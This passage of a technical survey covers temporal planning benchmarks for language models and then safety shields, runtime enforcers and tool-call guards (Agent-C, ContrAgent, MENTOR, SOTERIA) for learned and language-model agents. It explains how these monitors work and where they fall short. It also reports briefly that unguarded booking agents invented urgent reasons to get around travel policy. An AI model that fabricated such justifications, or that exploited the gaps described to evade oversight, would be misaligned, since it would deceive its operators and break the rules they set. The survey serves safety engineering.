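| Check | Direct planning | PDDL2.1 formaliser | CP-SAT formaliser |
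|---|---|---|---|
| Right number of steps | 61 | 99 | 100 |
| Right durations | 61 | 24 | 100 |
| Ordering rules kept | 61 | 10 | 99 |
| Goals kept | 61 | 1 | 100 |
| Right total time | 41 | 45 | 98 |
| Whole plan correct | 39 | 5 | 94 |

Direct planning scored about 61% on each of the first four checks because an answer that failed one usually failed them all. If a model produced a complete answer that a program could read, it usually had the steps and rules right, but it could still miscalculate the time. In one breakfast problem, the cook can pour the eggs only once the pan is hot and buttered, which takes 310 seconds, and the eggs are whisked, which takes 360. Gemini listed both rules correctly but used only the first to calculate the total, which was 50 seconds too short.

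The PDDL2.1 formaliser almost always listed the right number of steps but left out most of the rules between them. To state in PDDL2.1 that step 2 must precede step 4, the model has to define a marker for "step 2 is done," have step 2 set it and step 4 require it, and include it in the goal. If the model omits one of these, the solver may still return a plan that ignores the rule. For CP-SAT, the same rule is a single entry naming the two steps.

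The 1% figure for goals may overstate the problem. In the paper's example of an incomplete goal, the model included one completion marker for each of the five steps but left out most of a second set of markers.

In a further experiment, the models only had to list the steps, durations and ordering rules in a neutral format, and an ordinary program translated the list. Accuracy with PDDL2.1 rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so the models could identify these details correctly for most tasks but had failed to write them in PDDL2.1. With a perfect list, accuracy was 83.9% with PDDL2.1 and 100% with CP-SAT, so some of the remaining PDDL2.1 failures come from the translating program or the solver.

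These scores depend on the set-up. When DeepSeek wrote directly for CP-SAT in this experiment, it scored 48%, compared with about 98% in the main experiment on problems of the same five sizes.

A faithful translation also isn't always a sensible one. One problem asks for a cake in five steps, including 15 minutes of preheating the oven and 45 minutes of mixing and baking. The problem doesn't require the oven to be hot before baking starts, so the official answer begins the last step at minute 8 and finishes at minute 53. GPT-5-mini's PDDL2.1 version added rules that the oven must be hot and the pans greased first. Its plan finished at minute 62, which the benchmark counted as an error, though a real cook would prefer it. For a safety guarantee, the danger lies mostly in dropping rules, because a missing rule can allow harm, while an added one usually just makes the plan longer.

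Even if the translation is correct, the solver can make mistakes. *BiPOP* (2026), a planning system for two-armed robots, checks each schedule with a separate validator because its solver occasionally returns schedules that break the timing rules. The system also gives every action the same duration, so its plans specify the order and overlap of the steps but not how long each one really takes.

### Limited equipment and tasks that change

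On Robo Challenge, the CP-SAT formaliser solved 98.8% of the problems, the PDDL2.1 formaliser 51.1% and direct planning 39.8%. Direct planning solved 97.5% of the easy problems but only 3.8% of those that required choosing which orders to fill before a deadline. A typical mistake was to lose track of equipment. In one plan, Gemini put fish in the only fryer for 8 seconds and added potatoes 3 seconds later, while the fish was still frying.

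The near-perfect CP-SAT score partly reflects how well the benchmark suits the solver, which Zhang and colleagues also used to compute the official best times. On the original Robotouille tasks, the same method scored 0% because its schedules ignored where the robot was and what it was holding. Zhang and colleagues regarded such details as separate from asynchronous planning and left them out of Robo Challenge, but a deployed robot would still need a way to track them.

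Every method did worse when the problem changed during execution. In one online problem, a kitchen is making a grilled chicken sandwich when an order for something to cut arrives after about 2 seconds, followed 3 seconds later by an order for something to grill. The model must replan the remaining steps without changing those already finished or running. Direct planning solved 23.9% of the online problems, the PDDL2.1 formaliser 0.7% and the CP-SAT formaliser 46.1%.

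The model's output was a bigger obstacle than CP-SAT itself. The output had the wrong format in 20.9% of cases and described an invalid problem in another 27.9%. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly required potatoes to finish boiling before anyone mashed them. But the potatoes were already boiling, so boiling was no longer on the list of steps to schedule, and the checking program rejected the rule because it referred to that step.

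The researchers then had the model report only what each event had changed, such as a new order or deadline, instead of writing a complete new description. A program kept the finished steps fixed and the running steps at their original start times, and CP-SAT rescheduled the rest. This raised the score to 84.5%. The gap among the four models shrank to about 2 points, with DeepSeek rising from 3.6% to 83.6%. Most of the remaining failures were in the one-seventh of problems that involve choosing which orders to fill.

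An operator could apply the same idea to the database move. If the copy proved corrupt at minute 17, the language model would report the failure, and a program would keep the existing clocks and deadlines. Because the model would not rewrite the whole problem, it could not accidentally drop the 40-minute deadline.

### What a high score leaves open

All three benchmarks state every duration exactly, even the online one, where events add or alter work. Only the fastest schedule counts as correct, so the scoring also rewards plans that would be fragile under uncertainty. If a benchmark stated that the database copy takes 20 minutes and the switch-over takes 4, the only correct answer would start the switch-over at minute 20. With the real bounds, that schedule obeys the rules only if the copy ends between minutes 15 and 20. If the copy ends at minute 21, the agent sends users to an incomplete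 database.

The online tests also don't count the time a model spends thinking. The instructions let the first new action start at the moment of the event.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to supply the durations, and language models seem to be poor at estimating even their own. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models to predict how long they would take to complete a task. Their estimates were 4 to 7 times too high, often giving minutes for tasks that finished in seconds. The models also did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take longer when the pairs were chosen so that the harder-looking task was not necessarily the slower one. An agent that set its own duration bounds this way could give up on a job it had ample time to finish.

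### Stronger models and late results

Zhang and colleagues tested four small or fast models, not their developers' most capable ones. Nobody appears to have published results for stronger models on the same three benchmarks, so the best models of late 2026 may not show the same drop from 96% to 5%.

Other recent tests suggest that stronger models are much better at finding a workable plan but still fall short of the best one. *DualWorldBench* (2026) compared models' delivery routes with those of exact solvers, which use dynamic programming to build the best route from the best solutions to smaller problems. Proprietary models earned 96% of the solver's reward in one setting and 82% in the hardest, while open-source models earned 35% and 24%. Even the strongest models took longer routes than the solvers did.

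*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of uncontrollable delays. In its 200 tasks, a main agent keeps working while other agents carry out parts of the job, and the situation may have changed by the time those agents return their results. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one than when they arrived together (26.0% on average, compared with 29.7%).

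The drop is small compared with the 70% of tasks that the agents failed even when results arrived together. But the agents scored poorly on a separate measure of how they handled incoming results, with the lowest scores when a report arrived twice or a helper failed. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores on that measure by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. A strategy for a timed game already contains a response to each event in the game's model, so the executor doesn't need to rebuild the plan when one occurs.

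### Learning where to search

Machine learning can also speed up the formal methods without replacing them. A solver often has many branches to explore, and a learned program can choose which one to explore first while the solver still checks the result.

Osanlou, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Disjunctive Temporal Networks with Uncertainty under Restricted Time-Based Controllability*, did this for STNUs extended with "or" limits, such as two copies that must not share a connection. Their search builds a tree of decisions. At each point, the agent either starts an event now or waits for a set period. After a wait, the tree branches for every combination of uncontrollable events that might have happened during it, and a strategy must succeed in every branch. The tree doesn't specify when during the wait these events happened, so each limit must hold for every possible time in that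 period.

A graph neural network, a learned program that takes a graph as input, estimates how likely each decision is to lead to a strategy, and the search tries the most promising decision first. After training on 25,000 examples, the network was right 84% of the time on 5,000 others. When it is wrong, the search wastes time on a bad branch, but the guarantee still holds because the search accepts a strategy only if the limits hold in every branch.

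The fixed waits, not the neural network, can cause the method to miss strategies. Suppose the switch-over had to start exactly 2 minutes after the copy ends. An agent could easily do this by watching for the end of the copy, but the search finds no strategy because it treats that moment as known only to within an interval. A negative result therefore rules out only the restricted kind of strategy that the method searches for.

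In practice, the search rarely missed a strategy. On 1,332 existing test problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, the search without the neural network settled 56%, and an established solver that looks for unrestricted strategies settled 37%. Where the established solver had an answer, the search reached the same one 97% of the time.

Guiding the search with a neural network solved only 6% more of these mostly small problems, but it helped far more on larger ones. On 500 networks with 25 to 30 controllable events each, the plain search solved 2, the best guided version solved about 25 (1,150% more), and the established solver solved none. Even with guidance, about 95% of the largest networks remained unsolved after 3 minutes each. On the larger networks, no method proved within the time limit that a strategy was impossible.

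In *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis* (2022), Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues used the same division of labour for games without clocks. They trained a guide by reinforcement learning on small versions of a problem, and it outperformed the existing hand-written guide overall on larger ones. The underlying algorithm still either finds a strategy or concludes that there is none. A later paper on this approach, *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), warns that a poor guide can lead the search into dead ends or an explosion of states.

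One protection is to combine the learned guide with other methods. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) describes a program that learns a correction to an existing guide instead of learning one from scratch. Its temporal planner balances the learned guidance with systematic search.

### Learning a strategy, then proving it

A learned program can also propose the whole strategy if a verifier checks it afterwards. Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems*, do this for groups of robots or vehicles whose tasks take uncertain amounts of time. Their method simulates many runs of a timed game and uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions tend to work. It then restricts the agents to those actions and uses a model checker to examine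 every remaining run.

Checking a learned strategy is often much easier than solving the game, because the model checker no longer has to consider every action the agents could take, though it must still consider every delay. In the database move, a learner might settle on always waiting 5 minutes after the copy ends, and it would be rewarded in most simulated runs. The model checker would find the run that finishes at minute 41 and reject the strategy.

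A rejection doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the learner may have missed a good strategy. The method gives up such proofs to handle more agents. Gu and colleagues also report compressing large strategies to as little as 0.05% of their original size while keeping them correct, which would help when a strategy is too large for a small onboard computer.

### The comparison nobody has made

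No published study appears to compare a synthesised timed strategy with a learned planner on the same task with uncontrollable delays. Zhang and colleagues compare language models with solvers, but only on tasks where every duration is known. Osanlou and colleagues include uncontrollable durations, but the methods they compare all return proven strategies, so these methods differ in speed and coverage but not in safety.

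The closest work is on factory scheduling. *Learning to Solve Job Shop Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2024) trains a scheduler by reinforcement learning on jobs with uncertain durations. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) compares STNU-based strategies with constraint-programming methods under random durations, but not with a learned scheduler. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) mentions learned schedulers as an alternative and contrasts them with STNUs, which come with a guarantee.

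A useful comparison would have to choose the delays as an opponent would, because random delays can make an unsafe planner look safe. For example, the planner that always waits the full 5 minutes before the switch-over misses the 40-minute deadline in about 1 run in 160 if the copy and switch-over times are independent and spread evenly over their ranges. It then has a slightly better than even chance of passing all of 100 random tests. But it fails every time if an opponent picks a 30-minute copy and a 6-minute switch-over.

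## Can a shield keep a learned agent safe and on time?

A planner that always waits 5 minutes after the copy ends can break the rules of the database move only if the copy takes more than 29 minutes. The operator could retrain or replace the planner, but adding a shield is a smaller change. The planner still waits as usual, and the shield starts the switch-over at minute 34 if the planner hasn't already started it.

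### Listing every safe action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* builds a shield from two automata, one that expresses the safety property and another, the abstraction, that coarsely models how the world can respond to the agent. The two form a safety game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent then chooses an action. An algorithm removes the states from which the environment can force a violation, as in the timed game for the database move. The remaining states are the winning region, *W*.

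An ordinary controller needs only one safe action in each state, but a shield keeps all of them. If the game is in state *g* and the environment has just chosen *l*, the shield permits the actions

{*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*},

where δ gives the next state. Whichever of these the learner picks, the run stays in *W*.

The paper's example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least 3 seconds to limit wear. Within these rules, an agent learns which water levels keep the heating bill low. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

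For the database move, the only safe action while the copy is running is to wait. Once the copy has ended, the agent may either wait or start the switch-over. Waiting is no longer safe 5 minutes after the copy ends, or once minute 34 arrives.

The paper also proves that its shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation while staying within the limits of the abstraction. So if the copy ends at minute 12 and the planner chooses to wait until minute 17, the shield allows the wait.

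### Filtering choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of actions before each decision, and guarantees that the list contains every safe action and no unsafe ones. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It guarantees that every action carried out is safe and that safe choices are left unchanged. Both guarantees hold during and after training, provided that the world behaves as modeled.

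A pre-shield needs an agent that can choose from a restricted list of actions. A post-shield also works with an agent that has already been trained, even if the agent receives no signal that the shield exists.

Post-shields complicate training because someone has to decide how to reward a choice that the shield replaced. A penalty discourages the agent from repeating the unsafe choice but may not eliminate it. Crediting the agent with the reward for the replacement gives it no reason to change. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. In the 2017 paper, the agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a test with a robot that had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, the only version that found the best path used rankings of three actions and no penalties.

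Some shields limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, their pre-shield permits the least risky one, so the agent always has an action available.

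The threshold applies to each decision, so the total risk over a run can exceed it. Designers who need a worst-case guarantee can model random events as moves by an opponent.

A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed safe action, such as braking or doing nothing, as a simple option. In the database move, doing nothing is the only unsafe action at minute 34, so it would be the wrong replacement there.

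### Shields for real time

The 2017 shields work in discrete steps, and the agent acts at every step. In real time, an agent can fail just by letting time pass. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds shields from timed automata and uses UPPAAL TIGA to solve the resulting games.

The timed pre-shield lists the actions the agent may take, which can include "wait." It recalculates the list whenever an event occurs or enough time passes to change what is safe. If the database copy ends at minute 17, the list contains "start" and "wait" until minute 22, and then only "start."

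Taking "wait" off the list helps only if the agent then acts at once. A program that selects from the list at every instant will. A language-model agent that is still generating text or waiting for another tool to respond may not check the list until minute 23. Bloem and colleagues note that a pre-shield works only with a system that chooses from the options the shield supplies.

Their timed post-shield can act by itself. It contains one monitor that compares the agent's outputs with the rules and another that does the same for the shield's own outputs. A third component determines what the shield may do at each point:

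- Until the agent makes a mistake, the shield copies the agent's outputs.
- After a mistake, the shield may produce any safe output at any time.
- If any further waiting would leave the winning region, the shield may act even though the agent has made no mistake. Bloem and colleagues call this a last-chance action.

The last-chance actions are an exception to the rule against unnecessary interference. At the last safe moment, the shield cannot determine whether the agent is about to act. If the shield waited and the agent did not act, it would be too late to prevent a violation.

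In the database move, suppose the copy takes 30 minutes and the planner is set to start the switch-over at minute 35. The shield starts it at minute 34, and the switch-over finishes by minute 40. When the planner sends its own command at minute 35, the shield must discard it because the switch-over is already running.

### Why a veto cannot meet a deadline

A shield that can block commands but not issue them has the same weakness as the halting guards in the first section. If the agent never starts the switch-over, the shield has nothing to block, and the copy goes stale.

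If the shield can only veto, the agent decides whether to keep waiting, so the timed game must treat waiting as an uncontrollable move. From the location Copied, the agent can then always reach Broken by waiting too long, so no state in Copied is winning any more. Because the copy must eventually end, the initial state isn't winning either. The algorithm would correctly report that no veto-only shield exists for these rules. If the operator dropped the 5-minute rule and the deadline, a veto would be enough.

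A shield that can act needs its own permission to start the switch-over and its own way of detecting that the copy has ended. It also becomes another component that can start the switch-over by mistake.

### Handing control back

After correcting the agent, a shield should return control to it, since the agent may be much better at the job than the shield. But the agent's internal state may no longer match the real situation. In the example above, the planner's records may show a switch-over that began at minute 35. If the shield had blocked the planner's attempt to start at minute 12, the planner might next announce that users had moved to the new server.

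A shield can observe the agent's outputs but not its internal state. Bloem and colleagues therefore give it a set of fault models, each describing one way the agent might have gone wrong. For example, the agent might have jumped to the wrong stage of the job, failed to reset a clock, or swapped the readings of two clocks. During recovery, the shield compares the agent's outputs with every fault model and discards the models that don't fit. It returns control when all the remaining models match the real state. Designers can require the shield to guarantee recovery either eventually or within a fixed time *T*.

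This guarantee assumes that the agent makes only one error, that one of the fault models covers that error, and that the agent otherwise follows the rules. A planner that has learned to make an error will repeat it, which violates the assumption. The safety guarantee still holds because it applies to any agent, but the shield may have to keep control for a long time.

In some systems, no shield can guarantee recovery. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a clock that never resets. If an error changes the agent's version of that clock, nothing later will correct it. The total-time clock *t* in the database game also never resets. An operator could solve this by sending the agent the true time after each correction, but the agent would then have to accept information from the shield. Covering every possible error of a given type can also require exponentially many fault models.

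### A platoon of cars

Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on simulated cars following a leader in a line. An agent trained by reinforcement learning controlled the followers and earned more reward for keeping the line short. A gap of 5 metres or less counted as a crash. Each car could drive at up to 20 metres per second and change its acceleration once per time unit. A run lasted at most 2,000 time units.

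The shields were the basic type, which does not guarantee recovery. Some agents had a shield only after training, and others had one both during and after training. No shielded run ended in a crash.

| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield after training only | Reward, shield during and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
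| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The paper gives the number of simulations as 10,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, but only 1,000 fits its other results. Unshielded runs with 10 cars lasted 544 time units on average, but the average would be above 1,800 if over 9,000 of 10,000 runs had reached the full 2,000. The unshielded agent therefore crashed in 98% of runs with 10 cars and about 1% of runs with 4.

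When crashes were common, adding a shield after training raised the reward, partly because a crash ends the run and the agent can earn nothing more. With 4 cars, where crashes were rare, the shield cut the reward by more than a third. The lead car chose its accelerations at random, so it seldom sped up fully and then braked to a halt. The unshielded agent exploited this by driving closer, but the shield had to allow for the worst case.

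Agents that had also trained with a shield earned the least in every row except the last. Bloem and colleagues say that this result needs more experiments. The tests also provide little evidence about deadlines, because the rule concerned distance and the agent had to choose an acceleration at every time unit, so it could not fail by not responding.

### Continuous states and UPPAAL Stratego

The clocks in a timed automaton all run at the same rate, but speed, voltage and temperature change in more complicated ways. A hybrid system combines such continuous change, usually described by differential equations, with sudden jumps. For many hybrid systems, no algorithm can always determine which states are reachable, so nobody can compute an exact shield in general.

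Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, approximate the answer by simulation. They use UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that extends UPPAAL TIGA with learning, so it can search among safe actions for a strategy with a low expected cost. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of possible states into a grid of small cells.
2. For each cell and action, simulate the system from evenly spaced starting points in the cell, and record the cells where it ends up at the agent's next decision.
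3. Solve the resulting safety game. A cell is safe if it has an action for which every recorded destination is also safe.
4. Let UPPAAL Stratego learn a strategy that uses only the safe actions.

In one test system, a player must keep a ball bouncing. The player can try to hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Without a shield, UPPAAL Stratego learned a strategy that needed about 48 hits in 2 minutes. The strategy was unsafe even though training had included a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop.

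The simulations in step 2 can miss a destination, so the shield is not proven safe. To test it, Brorholt and colleagues ran a million episodes with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might rarely attempt anything unsafe. On a grid of 900,000 cells for the ball, a shield built from two starting points per dimension allowed an unsafe run. With four or more starting points per dimension, the test found no unsafe runs.

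If a million runs produce no violation, we can be 99% confident that the violation rate is below about 5 in a million. The paper gives the matching figure, at least 99.9995% safe, for three other systems. For the ball it gives 99.9999%, which would take several million runs to support. These rates are still measured in simulation, and an opponent could look for the rare state that the simulations missed.

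Computing a shield with a proof for the ball took 41 hours on a finer grid. The simulation method took 19 minutes on the same grid, and the two shields were largely the same.

The other systems were a cruise control, a voltage converter, an oil pump and a random walk. The random walk is the closest to the database move. A walker must cross a finishing line before time runs out and can choose slow, cheap steps or fast, expensive ones. The length and duration of each step are uncertain. In most positions, the shield either permits both kinds of step or can no longer guarantee that the walker will finish in time. It requires fast steps only in a narrow band between these two regions.

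Computing a shield took from 41 seconds for a coarse model of the converter to more than 5 hours for the most detailed model of the oil pump.

### What the shield did to performance

Brorholt and colleagues compared three kinds of learner on each system. Unshielded learners received penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations during training. Post-shielded learners trained in the same way and received a shield afterwards. Pre-shielded learners had a shield from the start, so they never tried an unsafe action.

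With low penalties, the unshielded learners had the lowest costs of all, but they broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made violations rarer without ruling them out. The paper shows the costs of unshielded learners only as charts, but it gives exact figures for the shielded cruise control, where a lower cost means following the car in front more closely:

| Shield | How the shield chose a replacement | Cost | Interventions |
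|---|---|---|---|
| After training | at random among safe actions | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training | to intervene as little as possible | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | to keep the cost low | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training | by the agent's own preferences | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| During training | not needed | 6,912 | none |

Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39%, while the best rule for choosing replacements lowered it by 5%. Training with the shield teaches the agent the best way to behave within the limits, whereas an agent trained without it may learn to rely on states that the shield later forbids.

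In the platoon experiment, by contrast, training with a shield lowered the reward. That shield corrected the agent's choices during training, whereas the shield here removed unsafe choices beforehand. The learning algorithms also differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

### Newer tools

The 2023 method required an agent that acts at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that removes this restriction and builds the shield automatically from a UPPAAL model. This brings the method closer to plans with uncertain delays, such as the database move, where the agent acts when the copy ends.

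The tool also makes shields more compact. A fine grid can have millions of cells, but a shield often permits the same actions in neighbouring cells. Coshy merges such cells into larger blocks and stores the result as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to a list of permitted actions. The smaller shield permits exactly the same actions as the original.

Automation introduces two new sources of error. Coshy samples random events, whereas the earlier method covered them systematically, so it can miss rare ones unless the user asks for more repetitions. Users can also leave variables out of the grid to save time, but the paper warns that a bad choice can make the shield unsound. In the database move, leaving out the total-time clock *t* would produce a shield that enforced the 5-minute rule but ignored the deadline.

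*Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shields to ω-regular objectives, which are requirements on infinite runs. They include safety properties and goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The paper criticises methods that build the requirements into training, because any change to the requirements then means computing a new strategy. A shield outside the learned policy avoids this. Pranger and Könighofer mention another recent variant that replaces the fixed fallback action with a planner, which tries to keep the agent safe and still make progress on its task.

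### Enforcers that edit events

Research on runtime enforcement, which started from computer security, arrived at similar tools. According to the survey in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, the first enforcers could only halt a program. Later ones could suppress events, insert them, or hold them in a buffer until they were safe to release. Enforcers for real-time rules mostly delayed events, and those that could edit events instantly worked only at clock ticks.

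The paper's survey also separates provisions from obligations. A provision, such as "don't switch over before the copy ends," depends on what has happened so far, while an obligation, such as "switch over within 5 minutes after the copy ends," depends on what happens later.

An enforcer that can delay events is enough for the provision. If the agent sends the start command at minute 12, the enforcer holds it and releases it when the copy ends. Delaying the command is better than vetoing it because the agent doesn't have to send it again. The obligation still requires an enforcer that can insert a command.

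The 2026 enforcer can keep a learned agent both safe and on time, and it monitors the system continuously between clock ticks. It must respond to every event immediately and leave the agent's commands unchanged when they are safe. The paper demonstrates the enforcer on a cruise control whose faulty controller sends one command per second. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front.

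In the example run, the gap starts at 95 metres, and the rules allow acceleration only when it is at least 100. At second 1, the controller commands the car to accelerate. The enforcer delays the command until second 1.29, when the gap reaches 100 metres. At second 5.22, the gap falls below 100, and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another command to accelerate at second 9 and inserts a command to slow down at second 10.67. Without the enforcer, the controller's commands would have brought the car too close.

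The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average. This is fast enough for commands that arrive once per second, but the figure comes from a single 15-second run. A worst-case time would be more useful for a safety argument than an average.

The paper calls a property enforceable if every state that doesn't yet violate it has an action leading to another state that doesn't violate it. Taken literally, this condition is too easy to satisfy, because the model includes a "stutter" event that is available everywhere and changes nothing. Even a state in which a car is about to crash would meet the condition.

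The enforcer can act early enough because it uses thresholds such as 100 metres, which the researchers derived from a curve of safe speeds calculated backwards from the minimum gap. These thresholds serve the same purpose as a winning region. Suppose an engineer gave the enforcer only the original rules of the database move, and the copy took 30 minutes. The enforcer would insert the start command at minute 35, just before the 5-minute rule failed, and a 6-minute switch-over would finish at minute 41, which is too late. To prevent this, the engineer must first work out that the switch-over has to start by minute 34 and include that limit in the model.

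### Does a shield make the agent too cautious?

The platoon with 4 cars is the clearest evidence that a shield can keep a learned agent safe and on time. The shield prevented a crash in about 1% of runs and reduced the reward by over a third. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a crash is, and few people would refuse it for real cars.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports more favourable results from tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test and usually learned faster, because they didn't waste time on disastrous actions. In the video game, the shield made no difference to performance.

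A shield built from an exact game blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in the model, so any excess caution comes from the model. A rough calculation can rule out states that are actually safe. Brorholt and colleagues computed the bouncing-ball shield using the method that has a proof. With a time step of 0.002, this method classified even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the step produced a working shield but raised the computing time from about 24 hours to 41.

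A model can also be accurate about the worst case but include events that almost never happen. A risk threshold can help, though sometimes only a little. Suppose switch-over times in the database move are spread evenly between 2 and 6 minutes. A shield that accepts a 5% risk of missing the deadline would let the agent start as late as minute 34.2 instead of minute 34, a gain of only 12 seconds.

### The price of a model

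All these shields need a model or at least a simulator. The model can be much simpler than the world the agent works in, because it only has to include what matters for safety. The database shield's model, for example, can leave out the contents of the database and how the agent makes decisions.

Even so, Pranger and Könighofer think few people use shields because models are hard to build and to connect to learning software. Their software makes the connection in a few lines of Python, so the main obstacle left is building the model. The software can generate models automatically, but only for a family of grid-world test environments. For anything else, the user must write the model in PRISM, a specialised language that most reinforcement-learning researchers don't know.

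The user must also write a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model, and the proof doesn't cover this function. Suppose the copying tool reports "transfer complete" and then spends several more minutes verifying the data. If the translation function treats that report as the end of the copy, the shield will let the agent send users to an unverified database.

The model must also stay accurate while the agent runs. In the 2017 construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on.

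## What do the guards built for language-model agents guarantee?

A company that uses a language-model agent for customer service usually has a written policy, with rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order," but no model of the job with clocks and duration bounds. Several recent systems turn such a policy into formal rules and check each tool call against them before it runs. These systems resemble the shields of the previous section, but their rules govern the order of calls, not how long anything takes.

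The guards Agent-C, ContrAgent, MENTOR and SOTERIA all treat a run as a trace, which is an ordered list of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results.

### Checking one call at a time

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which gives developers a small language for writing rules about traces. For example, a rule for an online shop can require that each time the agent opens an order, it has already successfully looked up the order's customer by email earlier in the trace. Other rules require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. Rules can also refer to facts stored by the tools, such as how the customer originally paid.

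Agent-C works as follows:

1. The language model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C fetches any stored facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions, whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's prompt.

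With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C can regenerate only the rejected call from its start. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. In a test with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, regenerating only the call produced 40% less output text than resending the prompt, and the agent completed 42% of the shop's tasks instead of 37%.

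Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error state, for example because the agent stops before closing a file.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which replaces the solver with automata. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. A contract might assume that a company database supplies valid authorisations, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised amount. Both parts use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always," "eventually," "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

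Each part becomes an automaton that moves one step with every tool call. Suppose a contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has an approval but proposes a $50 refund, simple tests show that the call is a refund and exceeds the limit. The automaton then reaches a state from which no continuation can satisfy the contract, so ContrAgent blocks the call. The automaton's state summarises the past, so checking a call takes no longer late in a run than at the start. In one set of tests, a check took 0.16 milliseconds.

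Agent-C and ContrAgent both allow a call as long as the run *could* still satisfy the rules. This test is weaker than that of a timed game, where the agent must be able to satisfy the rules whatever the environment does. If the rules of the database move included clocks, the weaker test would let the agent start the switch-over at minute 37, because the switch-over might take only 2 or 3 minutes. A strategy from the timed game never starts it after minute 34. The difference matters less for rules about the order of calls, but it can still arise when a required step might fail.

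### Telling the agent what to do next

A blocked agent may try the same call again. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) saw this happen repeatedly with earlier guards, so their system also tells the agent which call would help. In their example, an agent books trips under a company's travel manual. It must check the distance before booking, may not book flights for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seats are available. Without a guard, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

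MENTOR does most of its work in advance:

1. Language models translate the manual into formulas about the order of calls and the duties the agent must complete. They also write separate limits on arguments, such as the class of a ticket.
2. A program turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result.
3. An algorithm marks the unsafe calls at each position in the game. These are calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that make progress on an unfinished duty. The method comes from the work on shields for infinite runs described in the previous section.

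During a run, MENTOR tracks the agent's calls through the game. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and supplies a ready-to-use distance check. If a call is safe but duties remain, MENTOR allows it and adds a reminder. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls.

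With an open-weight model, MENTOR can act while the model is still writing a tool call. It sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of useful ones. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable may be unsafe together. Changing the probabilities therefore can't guarantee a safe call.

SOTERIA starts earlier, by verifying a whole plan before the agent makes any calls. As He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe it, a language model writes the plan as a graph, in which the results of earlier calls determine which branch to take. A program verifier called Dafny then checks that

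- every call meets the conditions for using that tool,
- the plan can't get stuck partway, and
- every path through the plan satisfies every policy rule.

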